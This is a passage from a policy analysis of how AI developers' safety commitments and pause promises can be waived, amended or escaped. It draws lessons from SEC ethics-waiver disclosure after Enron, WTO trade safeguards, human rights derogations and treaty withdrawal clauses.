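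AI developers have a similar mix of audiences. Safety researchers read the footnotes and can refuse to work for a company, while investors and large customers could do it more financial harm but are less likely to notice a changed definition. In Lohmann's account of Germany, the regional governments paid little attention to inflation but fiercely defended their power to appoint members of the central bank's council, which made it slow and difficult for the national government to restructure the bank. This suggests that a body protecting its own powers can make a change difficult even if it is not expert in the subject. Anthropic's trustees might do the same if the company needed their consent for amendments.

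A high penalty for breaking a promise can also deter a company from making it. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argued that the penalty for going back on a strong commitment is a key reason policymakers avoid making one. In the first numerical example, a binding promise is worth making only while the chance of having to pause is below 62.5%, since 62.5% of 8 is 5. If the company's executives came to think the chance was 70%, the expected loss would be 5.6 and they would refuse to bind themselves. The best time to obtain a binding promise is therefore early, although that is also when everyone knows least about what the rule should say.

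Kydland and Prescott proposed making rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that new monetary and tax rules might take effect only after two years. A two-year delay would be too long for AI, where a company can release several generations of models in that time, but even a six-month delay would stop most companies from loosening a rule for an imminent launch.

### What changes as the threshold approaches

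The numbers in these examples would change in practice, probably most because of competition. A company with a small lead loses more sales by pausing. If a rival has just released a similar model, breaking the promise also harms the company less, because critics will find it harder to argue that one more release makes much difference.

The company will also have made commitments to other people. Suppose it spends $500 million a month on computing power under long contracts. It would still owe $1.5 billion for a three-month pause, although it could use some of the computers for safety research or to serve its existing models. The revenue that investors expect from the new model should affect the decision, but money already spent on training should not, because it is gone whether or not the company pauses. Business customers may have planned their own products around the release date, and some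 would switch to a rival.

Staff could make the promise easier or harder to keep. Employees who joined because of it may resign if the company breaks it, which gives the company a reason to keep it. But by then they may own shares whose value depends on the launch. They also become a smaller part of the company as it grows. A company of 300 could hardly operate if 100 employees resigned, but a company of 5,000 could replace them more easily.

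Uncertain evaluations make the promise easier to escape. In the first example, the company loses 3 by breaking the promise if everybody agrees that the model has reached the threshold. If the tests are ambiguous and convince only half of the company's critics, it might lose only 1.5. Its executives may not even think they are breaking a promise, because they can sincerely believe the more convenient reading of the evidence.

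Keeping a promise early on is weak evidence that a developer will keep it later. Anthropic reports that it could introduce its ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. This shows that it kept its commitment under those conditions, but not what it would have done if the safeguards had required a two-year pause.

A late pause may also be too short to work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a pause can satisfy two promises, to keep risk below a ceiling and to finish by a deadline. In the model, research during a pause that begins at time t reduces the hazard from w(t) to w(t)e<sup>−m(t)v</sup> after a time v, where m(t) is how quickly research reduces it. The hazard is highest on the first day of the pause, so the pause must begin before the hazard exceeds the ceiling. It must also last long enough to keep the hazard below the ceiling after work resumes, but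 no longer than the available lead. In one scenario, 12 months of learning is not enough.

In a simpler example with invented numbers, the hazard would peak at 1.5 times the ceiling without a pause, and each month of safety research cuts that peak by 10%. The company needs a four-month pause, because three months would still leave the peak about 9% above the ceiling. If its lead is only three months, it cannot keep both promises, however sincere it is. To keep both, it would have needed to build a longer lead or start the safety research sooner.

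Some pressures make a pause easier to keep. As the danger becomes more concrete, executives may become more afraid of causing a disaster, or of the lawsuits that would follow. Anthropic gave something up in its six-week delay, though a company that chooses when to stop can pick a time when it has relatively little to lose.

### If rivals would continue anyway

Some people would reject this whole account, arguing that pausing alone was never in the company's or the public's interest if rivals continued. On this view, breaking the promise corrects an old mistake. Karnofsky takes this position in part. The objection is serious because a pause that sends customers to a more careless developer can increase the total risk.

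From the company's standpoint, the objection doesn't apply to the first numerical example. The promise had an expected gain of 1.8 even after allowing for all the losses from a pause, including any sales lost to rivals. It would have been a mistake only if the company had badly underestimated those losses or the likelihood of a pause. Competition was foreseeable, since METR's original 2023 proposal already had a clause for rivals that rushed ahead.

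The public loses less from a pause than the company does, because much of what the company loses goes to its competitors. Suppose a pause costs the company 8, of which 6 is sales that move to other developers and 2 is a loss to the public because useful products arrive later. If the pause also prevents harm worth 4, the public gains 2. But the company would still launch if it would lose only 3 by breaking its promise, compared with 8 by pausing. If rivals continued and the pause prevented harm worth only 1, the public would lose 1, and the objection would be right about the pause itself.

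It could still be wrong about the promise. Suppose the prospect of a pause leads the company to build its safeguards earlier, which is worth 3 to the public. If there is a 40% chance of a pause that does net harm of 1, the promise is worth 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 to the public when it is made. Kydland and Prescott used patents to make a similar point. Once an invention exists, the public would benefit if everyone could copy it freely, but few people would cancel patents for this reason, because inventors would then expect future patents to be cancelled too.

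The early benefit is probably real. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop more accurate filters for dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, though the embarrassment of missing a public goal may also have contributed. But in this example, the promise becomes harmful to the public if a pause would do net harm of more than 7.5, since 40% of 7.5 is 3. A pause of several years that handed the lead to a reckless developer might well do that much harm, but a six-week pause probably would not.

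The objection is therefore strongest against an open-ended pause. A company that accepted the objection from the beginning could have promised to stop for three months at the threshold, whatever its rivals did, and to publish its test results during that time. That promise might have brought benefits worth 2 instead of 5, but the company would have been much more likely to keep it.

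## Disclosed waivers of corporate ethics codes

Since 2003, US securities rules have required public companies to disclose promptly when they release a top executive from their code of ethics. The requirement is meant to discourage such waivers, since breaking a promise usually hurts a company more when outsiders find out. Congress ordered the rules after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose board had let its finance chief run partnerships that did business with it. The rules set a short deadline and treat some inaction as a decision, and both features would be useful for safety overrides. But companies have disclosed very few waivers.

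### Enron and its finance chief

In June 1999, Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, proposed to manage a partnership, LJM1, that would make a deal with Enron. Fastow had a duty to get good terms for Enron but would profit personally if the partnership got them instead. Enron's code of conduct allowed this only after a finding that Fastow's role "will not adversely affect the interests" of the company.

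*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) describes how Enron made that finding. The chairman, Kenneth Lay, had the authority to make it but also put the proposal to the board, which ratified it on June 28. The directors saw little need for safeguards because they believed they were approving one deal with fixed terms, but they required Lay or Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, to represent the company if the terms changed. The terms later changed, and one payment rose from $50 million to $64 million, but the investigators found no evidence that either man had approved this or known about it.

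In October, Fastow asked to run a second, much larger partnership, LJM2, which would buy assets that Enron wanted to sell. The board's finance committee discussed the conflict of interest and recommended approval, and the full board agreed unanimously. The board required Enron's chief accounting officer and chief risk officer to approve every transaction with LJM2, and the audit committee to review the transactions once a year.

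Over the next 16 months, the directors added more controls or were told that management had added them. Skilling would also approve each transaction, the finance committee would review the transactions every quarter, and staff would complete a checklist on whether each deal was at arm's length. The investigators called these controls a genuine effort to protect Enron, but found them inadequate and poorly carried out. The audit committee's reviews, for example, were cursory. Fastow made at least $30 million from the partnerships.

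A waiver procedure does little to stop people who never ask for a waiver. Another employee, Michael Kopper, made at least $10 million, and the investigators found no evidence that he had obtained permission, although he had certified in writing that he was following the code.

Winokur had chaired the finance committee that recommended LJM2, so only the other two investigators, Powers and Troubh, assessed the board's conduct. They concluded that a conflict of interest that needed so many controls "should not have been approved in the first place".

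Enron announced large losses linked to LJM2 on October 16, 2001, and filed for bankruptcy less than two months later. The investigators did not examine the causes of the bankruptcy, so their report does not show that the board's permission caused it. They found that analysts and investors had generally ignored Fastow's two roles while the stock market was rising, so prompt disclosure of the board's decisions might have changed little at the time.

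### The disclosure rules

Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on July 30, 2002, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make companies disclose whether they had a code of ethics for their senior financial officers. Companies would also have to immediately disclose any change to the code or waiver of it. In its rules, the SEC (2003) also covered the chief executive, reasoning that a company would hold its top officer to at least the same standards as the finance staff. A company can choose to have no code if it explains why.

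Item 406 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on the content of company reports, defines a code of ethics. The code must be reasonably designed to deter wrongdoing and to promote honest conduct, accurate disclosure, compliance with the law, internal reporting of violations, and accountability (eCFR, *§ 229.406 (Item 406) Code of ethics*). The SEC had also proposed that codes promote the avoidance of conflicts of interest, but it dropped this as unnecessary because codes already had to promote the "ethical handling" of conflicts. A company could therefore write a code that permitted conflicts under certain conditions. The SEC also left the code's specific provisions, procedures and penalties to each company.

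Companies report waivers under Item 5.05 of the SEC's *Form 8-K*, the form for disclosing significant events between regular reports. Within four business days, the company must disclose the nature and date of the waiver and the name of the executive who received it, but it does not have to give a reason. The same deadline applies to amendments that affect the rules for these top executives, unless the changes are technical or administrative.

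A company may instead post the notice on its website if it said in its last annual report that it would do so. It can take the notice down after 12 months but must keep a copy for at least another five years in case the SEC asks for it.

The SEC's rules do not specify who may grant a waiver, but the stock exchanges' rules do. The SEC approved new requirements for codes at the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq in November 2003, according to FindLaw's *Corporate Ethics and Sarbanes-Oxley*. At both exchanges, only the board or one of its committees may grant a waiver to a director or executive officer. Nasdaq originally required the full board's approval, but later allowed a committee to approve waivers, a change described in Securities Law Blog's *NASDAQ Amends Rules For Waivers To Code Of Conduct* (2023). Nasdaq also requires every code to have an enforcement mechanism.

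These exchange rules stop chief executives from releasing themselves or their colleagues. They would not have stopped Enron, whose board voted for both partnerships.

### When doing nothing counts as a waiver

The SEC also requires companies to disclose "implicit waivers", because a company could otherwise avoid these rules by never making a formal decision. A company grants an implicit waiver when it fails to act within a reasonable time after an executive officer learns of a material departure from the code.

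Suppose a company's code forbids the finance chief to buy supplies from relatives. The chief executive learns that the finance chief has been doing this and decides to say nothing. Although nobody has approved the purchases, the company's silence at some point becomes a waiver that it has to disclose.

It is hard to tell when that point comes because the SEC does not define a reasonable time. The company therefore has four business days to report an event whose date is unclear. The rule also applies only if an executive officer knows about the departure from the code, which gives executives a reason not to ask about possible departures.

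### One disclosure from 200 companies

The best evidence on whether companies comply is *Placebo Ethics*, a 2010 study by Rodrigues and Stegemoller. In a random sample of 200 companies, they found one waiver disclosed under section 406 over five years.

To find out whether companies had granted waivers without disclosing them, researchers also checked the proxy statements that companies send to shareholders each year. Truth on the Market's *Disclosure of Ethics Waivers Under SOX* (2010) explains that a separate rule requires companies to list transactions with their own insiders in these statements. If a company reported a transaction that its code prohibited, it should also have disclosed a waiver.

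Rodrigues and Stegemoller found 33 instances in which companies appeared to have broken the disclosure rule. In another 70, the company avoided disclosure without breaking the rule, because its code was so weak that it no longer prohibited the kind of conflict that had led to the law.

The researchers also looked beyond their sample and found only 36 waivers filed with the SEC by any company in the six years after the law passed. Share prices generally did not react to them. Rodrigues and Stegemoller infer that companies disclose harmless waivers and keep quiet about troubling ones, or reveal them in less visible ways. Investors may also not care much about ethics waivers, which would explain why share prices did not react but not the 33 apparent violations.

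The SEC had expected far more reports. When it estimated the paperwork, it assumed that each company would report an amendment or a waiver about once every three years, or more than 300 reports for 200 companies over five years. Many of those would have been amendments, but one waiver is still a very low number.

The count of 36 filings probably misses many disclosures, because companies mostly post waivers on their own websites, according to Compliance Week's *Ethics Waivers Rare, Most Posted on Corporate Web Sites*. Those posts may be gone after a year. The comparison with proxy statements can reveal only waivers that involve transactions with insiders, so it would miss a waiver that excused an executive for misleading investors.

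*A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures in SEC 8-K*, by Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues, covers every Item 5.05 filing on Form 8-K from 2004 to 2020, while earlier studies had fewer than 50 observations. It gives a much fuller picture of what companies choose to file, but it cannot show how many waivers they left out.

Other research is more favourable to the codes themselves. Venzuela (2016), in *Study validates effectiveness of Sarbanes Oxley 406 Financial Code of Ethics*, reports that companies had to correct their published earnings less often when their senior financial officers had adopted a code. Well-run companies may be more likely both to adopt codes and to keep accurate accounts, so the code may not be the cause. Even if the codes did reduce corrections, the rule on waivers could have contributed very little.

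### Approval or waiver?

Companies could easily avoid disclosure, largely because the SEC had left unclear what counted as a waiver. It defined a waiver as the company's approval of a "material departure" from its code. But many codes allow an executive to do business with the company if independent directors approve, so an executive who gets that approval has arguably not departed from the code.

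*Placebo Statutes?* (Langevoort, 2010), a reply to Rodrigues and Stegemoller, traces how this reading spread. In December 2002, a committee of the American Bar Association asked the SEC to make clear that a company does not grant a waiver when it investigates an executive's conduct, or interprets its code, and finds no violation. The SEC did not address the point in its final rules, and Langevoort suspects that securities lawyers soon learned of the committee's view and adopted it. He cites two examples from *A Proposal to Revise the SEC Instructions for Reporting Waivers* (Mori, 2007): a prominent lawyer who advised clients to narrow what counted as a waiver, and a company whose code stated that an approval was not a waiver.

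Enron's code provided for approval, although people at the company called the board's decision a waiver. If "waiver" is read narrowly to exclude approvals that a code provides for, Enron would not have had to disclose the decisions that led Congress to write the rule.

As of April 2010, Langevoort knew of no high-profile case challenging the narrow reading and had not heard of senior SEC staff criticising it in their regular talks to lawyers. The staff also reviewed companies' filings and could have spotted the missing waivers at least as easily as the researchers did, but companies did not seem to have got into serious trouble over them.

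He is nevertheless more forgiving than Rodrigues and Stegemoller, because the statute was badly drafted, the SEC was writing several more important rules at the same time, and most lawyers feel no duty to fill a gap the regulator left. He also thinks a good code needs to prohibit only conflicts of interest that are secret or unfair to the company, rather than every conflict, and that review by independent directors is the normal way to check.

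Langevoort is probably right that some of the 70 weak codes reflected ordinary company law rather than a plan to avoid disclosure, but investors learned nothing promptly in either case. He agrees with Rodrigues and Stegemoller that section 406 as implemented was hardly worth the effort.

The proposed remedy would replace the waiver rule with a requirement for immediate disclosure whenever a company does business with its chief executive, finance chief or chief accounting officer, regardless of what its code says. A company could no longer avoid disclosure by weakening its code or calling a waiver an approval.

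### A similar rule for safety overrides

If a law applied the exchanges' rule to safety frameworks, a chief executive would need approval from the board or a board committee to set aside a required safeguard. The invented company's chief executive would need that approval before launching on June 22 without the required security. That would be a change at most of the largest developers, where executives make the final decision. But Enron's directors relied heavily on Fastow's own presentation when they approved LJM2. An AI company's directors would similarly learn about a model mainly from the executives who want to release it, so they would need to hear from the safety staff directly.

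The four-day deadline is much shorter than the 30 days that state AI laws allow for publishing an amendment. If it applied to AI safeguards, and a company waived one and launched on a Monday, the public would know by Friday. Unlike most of the state laws' notice rules, Item 5.05 covers waivers as well as amendments. Both have the same deadline, so a company gains no time by rewriting its ethics code first. However, the state laws require a justification, and Item 5.05 does not.

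Item 5.05 requires companies to name the executive who benefits from a waiver. A safety override usually has no single beneficiary, but a notice of the override could name the executive who accepted the risk.

The implicit waiver may be the most useful part of the SEC's rule to copy, because companies can set safety rules aside without deciding to. The missing model card for Grok 4 may be an example. Under a similar rule, xAI would have had to either publish the promised results within a reasonable time or disclose a waiver. An interim measure that stayed in place long after the full safeguard was due could also count as an implicit waiver.

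A safety rule could also avoid the SEC's vagueness about timing. For example, it could give a company 14 days to restore a required safeguard after any employee reports in writing that it is not working, and require the company to disclose a waiver if it missed that deadline. The 14 days would run from the employee's report, so executives would gain nothing by avoiding the news. Some repairs would take longer for good reasons, which the company could explain in the notice.

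The SEC's experience also suggests that a regulator is not enough if nobody tests what the rule means. A developer that launches a model under an exception clause can say it followed its framework, just as a company whose directors approved a conflict can say it followed its code. Rodrigues and Stegemoller's remedy would work here as well. A law could require a notice whenever a developer released a model against the written recommendation of its safety advisers, whether the release counted as an override, an exception or an ordinary decision under the framework. Advisers might then put fewer objections in writing, but the company could not avoid the notice by redrafting its framework.

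The existing rule might already apply to some AI developers, though the argument is indirect. A code of ethics has to promote compliance with the law, and SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If the chief executive of a large developer listed in the United States knowingly breached its framework, and the board found out but did nothing, a lawyer could argue that the company had implicitly waived its code and should have disclosed the waiver within four business days. The company would reply that the chief executive had interpreted the framework reasonably and that there was nothing to waive, which is essentially what the bar association argued in 2002.

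### Where the comparison breaks down

An ethics code mainly protects a company from its own executives. If Fastow got an unfairly good price from Enron, Enron lost the money, so independent directors had a reason to refuse. When a company launches a model without the required safeguards, it receives the revenue, while most of the people who might be harmed are outside the company. Directors with no personal stake in the launch may still want it for the same reason the chief executive does. A board vote is therefore a weaker check on a safety override than on a conflict of interest.

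Enron's ethics-code waivers partly resembled a safety override in that management also wanted the partnerships for the company's sake. Powers and colleagues found that many of the most significant transactions were apparently designed to improve Enron's financial statements. Some of them helped Enron overstate its earnings by almost $1 billion over about a year. The expected benefit to Enron may help explain why the directors kept adding controls instead of refusing permission.

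Directors can also judge a conflict of interest more easily than the risks of an AI model. If Fastow's partnership offered to buy a power plant, the board could ask what an unrelated buyer would pay. Directors have no market price to help them decide whether a 2% chance that someone steals a model's weights is acceptable, or whether the true chance is 2% or 10%.

The SEC's rules exist to inform investors, who can sell their shares or vote against directors if they dislike a waiver. But investors might welcome a safety override that brought a launch forward by six weeks, so a safety notice would have to reach people with other reasons to object, such as regulators, employees and safety researchers.

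Outsiders would also struggle to repeat Rodrigues and Stegemoller's study for AI companies. Rodrigues and Stegemoller could identify missing waivers because another rule made companies list the same transactions elsewhere. When an AI company doesn't disclose an override, there is usually no second public record of it. Illinois's independent audits could provide such a record from 2028, and researchers could then compare each audit with what the company had announced at the time.

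## How treaties handle suspension and exit

When a company waives its ethics code, few outsiders have both the means to notice and a reason to object. Governments that sign a treaty are often better placed to notice and object, because they lose something when another party stops complying. They have negotiated detailed rules on how a party may suspend its duties or leave. Trade agreements let a government protect an industry that imports have injured. Human rights treaties let a state declare a temporary suspension of some duties during an emergency, which is called derogation. Arms treaties usually let a state withdraw after giving notice.

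### Trade safeguards

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), signed in 1947 and now part of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), commits governments to keep their tariffs below agreed limits. Under Article XIX, a government may suspend this commitment if "unforeseen developments" lead to a surge of imports that causes or threatens serious injury to its producers. It normally has to notify and consult the exporting countries first. It can go ahead even if they object, but they may then withdraw trade benefits of about the same value.

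In an early dispute over this clause, Czechoslovakia complained that the United States had wrongly withdrawn a tariff concession on women's fur felt hats. A working party of governments reported on the case in 1951, and the WTO's official commentary, *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, sets out the working party's reasoning. Every member except the United States defined an unforeseen development as one that nobody could reasonably have expected the negotiators to foresee. A change in hat fashions did not meet this definition, but the working party accepted that the United States could not have foreseen how much the change would affect competition. The evidence of serious injury was inconclusive, so the working party gave the United States "the benefit of any reasonable doubt".

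The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, which took effect in 1995, made the procedure much stricter. A government must first hold an investigation in which importers and exporters can present evidence and respond to each other, and then publish its reasoning. It may not blame imports for injury that something else caused, and it must base any finding of threatened injury on facts rather than "allegation, conjecture or remote possibility". In an emergency it can raise tariffs provisionally for up to 200 days, but it should refund the increase if the full investigation does not find that imports caused or threatened serious injury.

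A safeguard can last up to four years. The government can extend it to a total of eight if protection is still necessary and the industry is adjusting to competition. If the measure will last more than a year, the government has to loosen it at regular intervals. Once it ends, the government generally has to wait as long as the measure lasted, and at least two years, before imposing another safeguard on the same product.

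If OpenAI's exception for responding to a rival's dangerous model worked this way, OpenAI would have to publish its evidence, let the rival dispute it, and restore its own safeguards in stages by a fixed date.

The WTO agreement also banned a common way around Article XIX, in which a government persuaded an exporting country to limit its own sales "voluntarily". These arrangements had required no proof of injury.

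A government that imposes a safeguard is supposed to offer compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods. If the two sides cannot agree within 30 days, the exporting countries may retaliate, but they have to wait three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard complies with the agreement. A government can therefore avoid retaliation if it meets these conditions and ends the safeguard within three years.

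The American steel tariffs of 2002 did not meet that standard. In March, President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on many steel products, planned to last three years. The European Union and seven other WTO members challenged them, and a WTO panel ruled in their favour in July 2003. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld the main findings that November. One fault was that the United States had counted imports from Canada and Mexico when assessing injury but exempted both countries from the tariffs.

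The European Union had prepared retaliatory tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, before the retaliation began, saying they had achieved their purpose. American companies that bought steel had also lobbied against the tariffs, so the threat of retaliation may not have been the only reason he lifted them.

The system is probably meant to work this way, but it was slow. American steelmakers had about 20 months of protection under a measure that broke the rules, and under the WTO's remedies the United States owed no compensation for those months.

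### The security exception

Article XXI of the GATT is much looser. It lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The government does not have to prove injury, offer compensation or set an end date.

The United States has long argued that only the government using this exception can judge whether it applies. In 2019, a WTO panel rejected that view in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over the transit of goods. It held that panels can check whether an emergency exists and whether the government is acting in good faith, but that the government has considerable freedom to decide what is necessary. The panel found that Russia had met the conditions.

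In 2018, the United States again imposed tariffs on steel, this time citing national security. Several trading partners retaliated without waiting for a ruling, arguing that the tariffs were really safeguards. WTO panels ruled against the United States in December 2022, finding no emergency of the required kind. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had blocked new appointments. The appeals could not be heard, so the rulings had no legal effect.

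The wording of the two exceptions explains only part of the difference between 2003 and 2022. By 2022 the United States had also become more hostile to the WTO, and might have ignored a ruling on safeguards too. But the phrase "which it considers necessary" in Article XXI gave it a legal argument that Article XIX would not have given it. OpenAI's exception is closer to Article XXI than to Article XIX, because OpenAI alone confirms that its conditions are met.

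### Why an escape should cost something

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) uses a model of two identical countries to explain why governments that want an agreement to last would include an escape clause, even though such a clause seems to weaken it. The governments first bargain over the penalty for using the clause, then repeatedly set their trade barriers as unpredictable events change how strongly domestic companies demand protection. Each government knows how much pressure it faces now, but not how much either will face later.

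An escape clause lets a government under extreme pressure raise its trade barriers for a while, accept a penalty and then return to compliance. Its partner tolerates this because it may need the clause itself one day. Without the clause, the government would break the agreement, and its partner might respond by ending cooperation altogether.

As with Lohmann's central banker, the penalty for using an escape clause has to be high enough to discourage routine use, but in a treaty it also has to be lower than what a government would lose by leaving. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement is worth 10 to a government, which loses 2 by keeping its promise in an ordinary year and 13 in a crisis. Without an escape clause, it would leave in a crisis, giving up 10 to avoid losing 13. With a penalty of 5, it would keep its promise in ordinary years, accept the penalty in a crisis, and remain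 in the agreement. If the penalty were only 1, it would use the clause every year. If the penalty were 11, it would still leave in a crisis.

Rosendorff and Milner argue that escape clauses also make agreements easier to reach. A government may refuse to sign a strict agreement if it is unsure it can always comply. Negotiators may also hold out longer for better terms if those terms will bind them in every future crisis. An escape clause makes the initial agreement less final, so each side has less reason to delay.

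The model also predicts that governments will more often use escapes that carry smaller penalties. Rosendorff and Milner note that economists have called antidumping law "a poor man's" escape clause. A government that accuses foreign companies of selling at unfairly low prices can raise tariffs without providing the compensation that a safeguard would require.

An AI company can usually get out of a commitment more easily by amending its safety framework than by invoking an exception, so making exceptions harder to use would achieve little unless amendments also became harder to make.

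### Suspending rights in an emergency

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted by the United Nations in 1966, has a derogation clause in Article 4. A government may suspend some rights during an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must tell the other parties, through the UN secretary-general, which rights it has suspended, why, and when the suspension ends. It can never suspend certain rights, including the right to life and freedom from torture and slavery.

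Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets a similar test, with a shorter list of rights that governments can never suspend. The main practical difference is that the European Court of Human Rights can give a binding judgment on a derogation, while the UN Human Rights Committee's findings on derogations from the Covenant do not bind governments in the same way.

The United Kingdom used Article 15 after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. Some of the detainees challenged this, and in December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency but ruled that it did not justify the detentions, because the power applied only to foreigners although some British citizens posed the same kind of threat. Parliament replaced the detention power in March 2005. The European Court reached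 a similar conclusion about the derogation in 2009.

The judges were willing to trust the government about the danger, which they could not easily assess, but they still asked whether its response was necessary. OpenAI's exception, by contrast, does not require the company to explain why a rival's carelessness makes weaker safeguards necessary. The true explanation would often be that stronger safeguards would delay a launch or annoy customers.

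### Which governments declare a suspension

*Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) found that 33 states had filed 586 notices of derogation from the Covenant and the European and American human rights conventions. Peru filed 264 of them.

To identify governments that did not derogate during an emergency, the researchers also compiled a list of emergencies, mainly from the US State Department's annual human rights reports. They found 1,193 cases between 1977 and 2007 in which a party to at least one of the treaties was in an emergency in a given year. Governments had a derogation in force in only about a fifth of these cases. Some of the other governments may not have needed to suspend any rights, so the lack of a derogation does not necessarily indicate a hidden violation.

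Stable democracies were more likely to derogate than other states, as were countries where a court could overrule the executive. In the full statistical model, which accounts for political violence, income and other differences, the estimated odds of derogating were about two and a half times as high for stable democracies and twice as high for countries with such courts. In years when a country derogated, an average of 89% of its notices identified the suspended rights and 86% gave an expected duration. Stable democracies were especially likely to include these details.

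Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that governments derogate mainly to reassure voters and judges at home. By filing a notice, a government tells them that the suspension is lawful and temporary, and they can hold it to that later. A government that does not fear its courts or voters gains little by filing one, because it can violate the treaty quietly.

The same may be true of AI companies. A company has a reason to declare an override if an auditor or regulator would probably discover an undeclared one. If discovery is unlikely, declaring the override only brings criticism. A developer that reports several overrides may therefore be under closer supervision than one that reports none. A law that required notices without giving anyone the power to check for missing ones might mostly burden the honest companies.

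Derogations during the COVID-19 pandemic did not follow the earlier pattern, according to *Pandemic Pass?*, which counts 18 notices from Guatemala and 17 from Peru. Public health emergencies may differ from wars and uprisings, or the pattern may have weakened.

Derogation clauses list rights that governments can never lawfully suspend, but these lists did not restrain the governments most inclined to violate those rights. *Do governments mean business when they derogate?* found that between 1981 and 2008, autocracies increased their violations during derogations, even of these protected rights. Democracies showed no statistically significant change.

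Time limits did not always prevent long suspensions either. Peru's constitution limited a state of emergency to 60 days but let the government extend it with a new declaration. Peru filed an average of 16.5 derogations a year from 1983 to 1992. Each was temporary, but together they lasted for years, as did NASA's six waivers for the shuttle's O-rings. The WTO's eight-year maximum avoids this problem because it includes every extension. An AI framework could also limit the total time that a company may operate without a required safeguard, however many extensions its executives approve.

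### Leaving a treaty

Most treaties that allow withdrawal require notice but no reasons. Arms control treaties require more. Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe those events, but it judges for itself whether they are serious enough.

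North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the withdrawal a day before the three-month notice period ended. On January 10, 2003, it announced that it was leaving with almost immediate effect, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

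A notice period is meant to give other governments time to negotiate or prepare a response. North Korea avoided nearly all of it by reusing notice it had given ten years earlier. The treaty could have prevented this by requiring a new three-month notice period after any suspension.

Under Article 20 of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, a state that wants to withdraw must give six months' notice and fully explain its reasons. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict is over, which prevents it from leaving when it would be most tempted to use mines.

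In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland said they would recommend leaving the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, because of the growing threat from Russia and Belarus (Liang, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, 2025). Finland later joined them. It had destroyed more than a million stockpiled mines after joining the treaty in 2012 (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, *Finland*). All five states gave notice between June and August. The last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on February 20, 2026 (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026).

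The five European states that withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty had a stronger claim to changed circumstances than most AI companies do, since Russia had launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Critics such as Human Rights Watch still argued that leaving put civilians at unnecessary risk (*Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025), and they had time to do so before the withdrawals took effect. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing mines only after they had left.

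In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security measures had to stop, without a notice period. With six months' notice, the old rule would have applied until November.

Ukraine could not use Article 20 because it was at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty has no suspension clause. Abramson reports that the other parties rejected this at their meeting in December, affirming that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Ukraine has not changed its position.

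Rosendorff and Milner's model helps explain what happened. Ukraine was fighting an invader that had never joined the treaty, and keeping to the ban would have harmed it far more than the other parties' disapproval did. A derogation clause might have let it use mines only in certain areas, report where it had laid them, and return to full compliance after the war. The clause might also have led other states to use mines more readily. The drafters chose a total ban, so a party that decided it could not comply had no lawful intermediate step.

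### How often states leave, and what it costs them

States occasionally withdraw from treaties. Between 1945 and 2004, they ratified multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations 32,021 times and left them 1,547 times. The withdrawals were concentrated in a small number of treaties, since states had left only 191 of the 5,416 concluded since 1945. Some withdrawals were routine, as when a state left an old labour convention because it had joined a newer one.

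Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* uses a narrower definition, counting only cases in which one state left and the others remained bound. It finds 572 such exits between 1945 and 2010, fewer than one for every hundred of the 74,255 ratifications. States may keep to their treaties because leaving would harm their interests, but they also tend to join treaties they expect to keep easily.

To estimate how much states lose by leaving treaties, Schmidt examined 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave. He compared how often the other members ratified new agreements with that state before and after it left, and did the same for countries outside the treaty. In the seven years after a departure, the members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the departing state. Countries outside the treaty showed no similar change, although they also knew about the departure.

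When a state broke a commitment, the reaction came mainly from governments that had shared it, and not everyone who learned of the breach trusted the state less. Similarly, when Anthropic rewrote its pause promise, it lost trust mainly among the people who had relied on that promise.

### Other parties and a single author

The table compares the treaty clauses with OpenAI's exception for a rival's dangerous model and with Anthropic's procedure for amending its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

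| | Trade safeguard | Human rights derogation | Treaty withdrawal | OpenAI's exception | Amendment of Anthropic's RSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Import surge that seriously injures an industry | Emergency threatening the life of the nation | Nuclear treaty: extraordinary events; landmine ban: any reason | Rival's dangerous model without comparable safeguards | None required |
| Judge | The government, then WTO panels | The government, then courts or a UN committee | The withdrawing state | OpenAI | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
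| Notice | Immediate, with consultation | To the other parties, with reasons | Three months; six for landmines | Public acknowledgement, no time stated | On or before the effective date |
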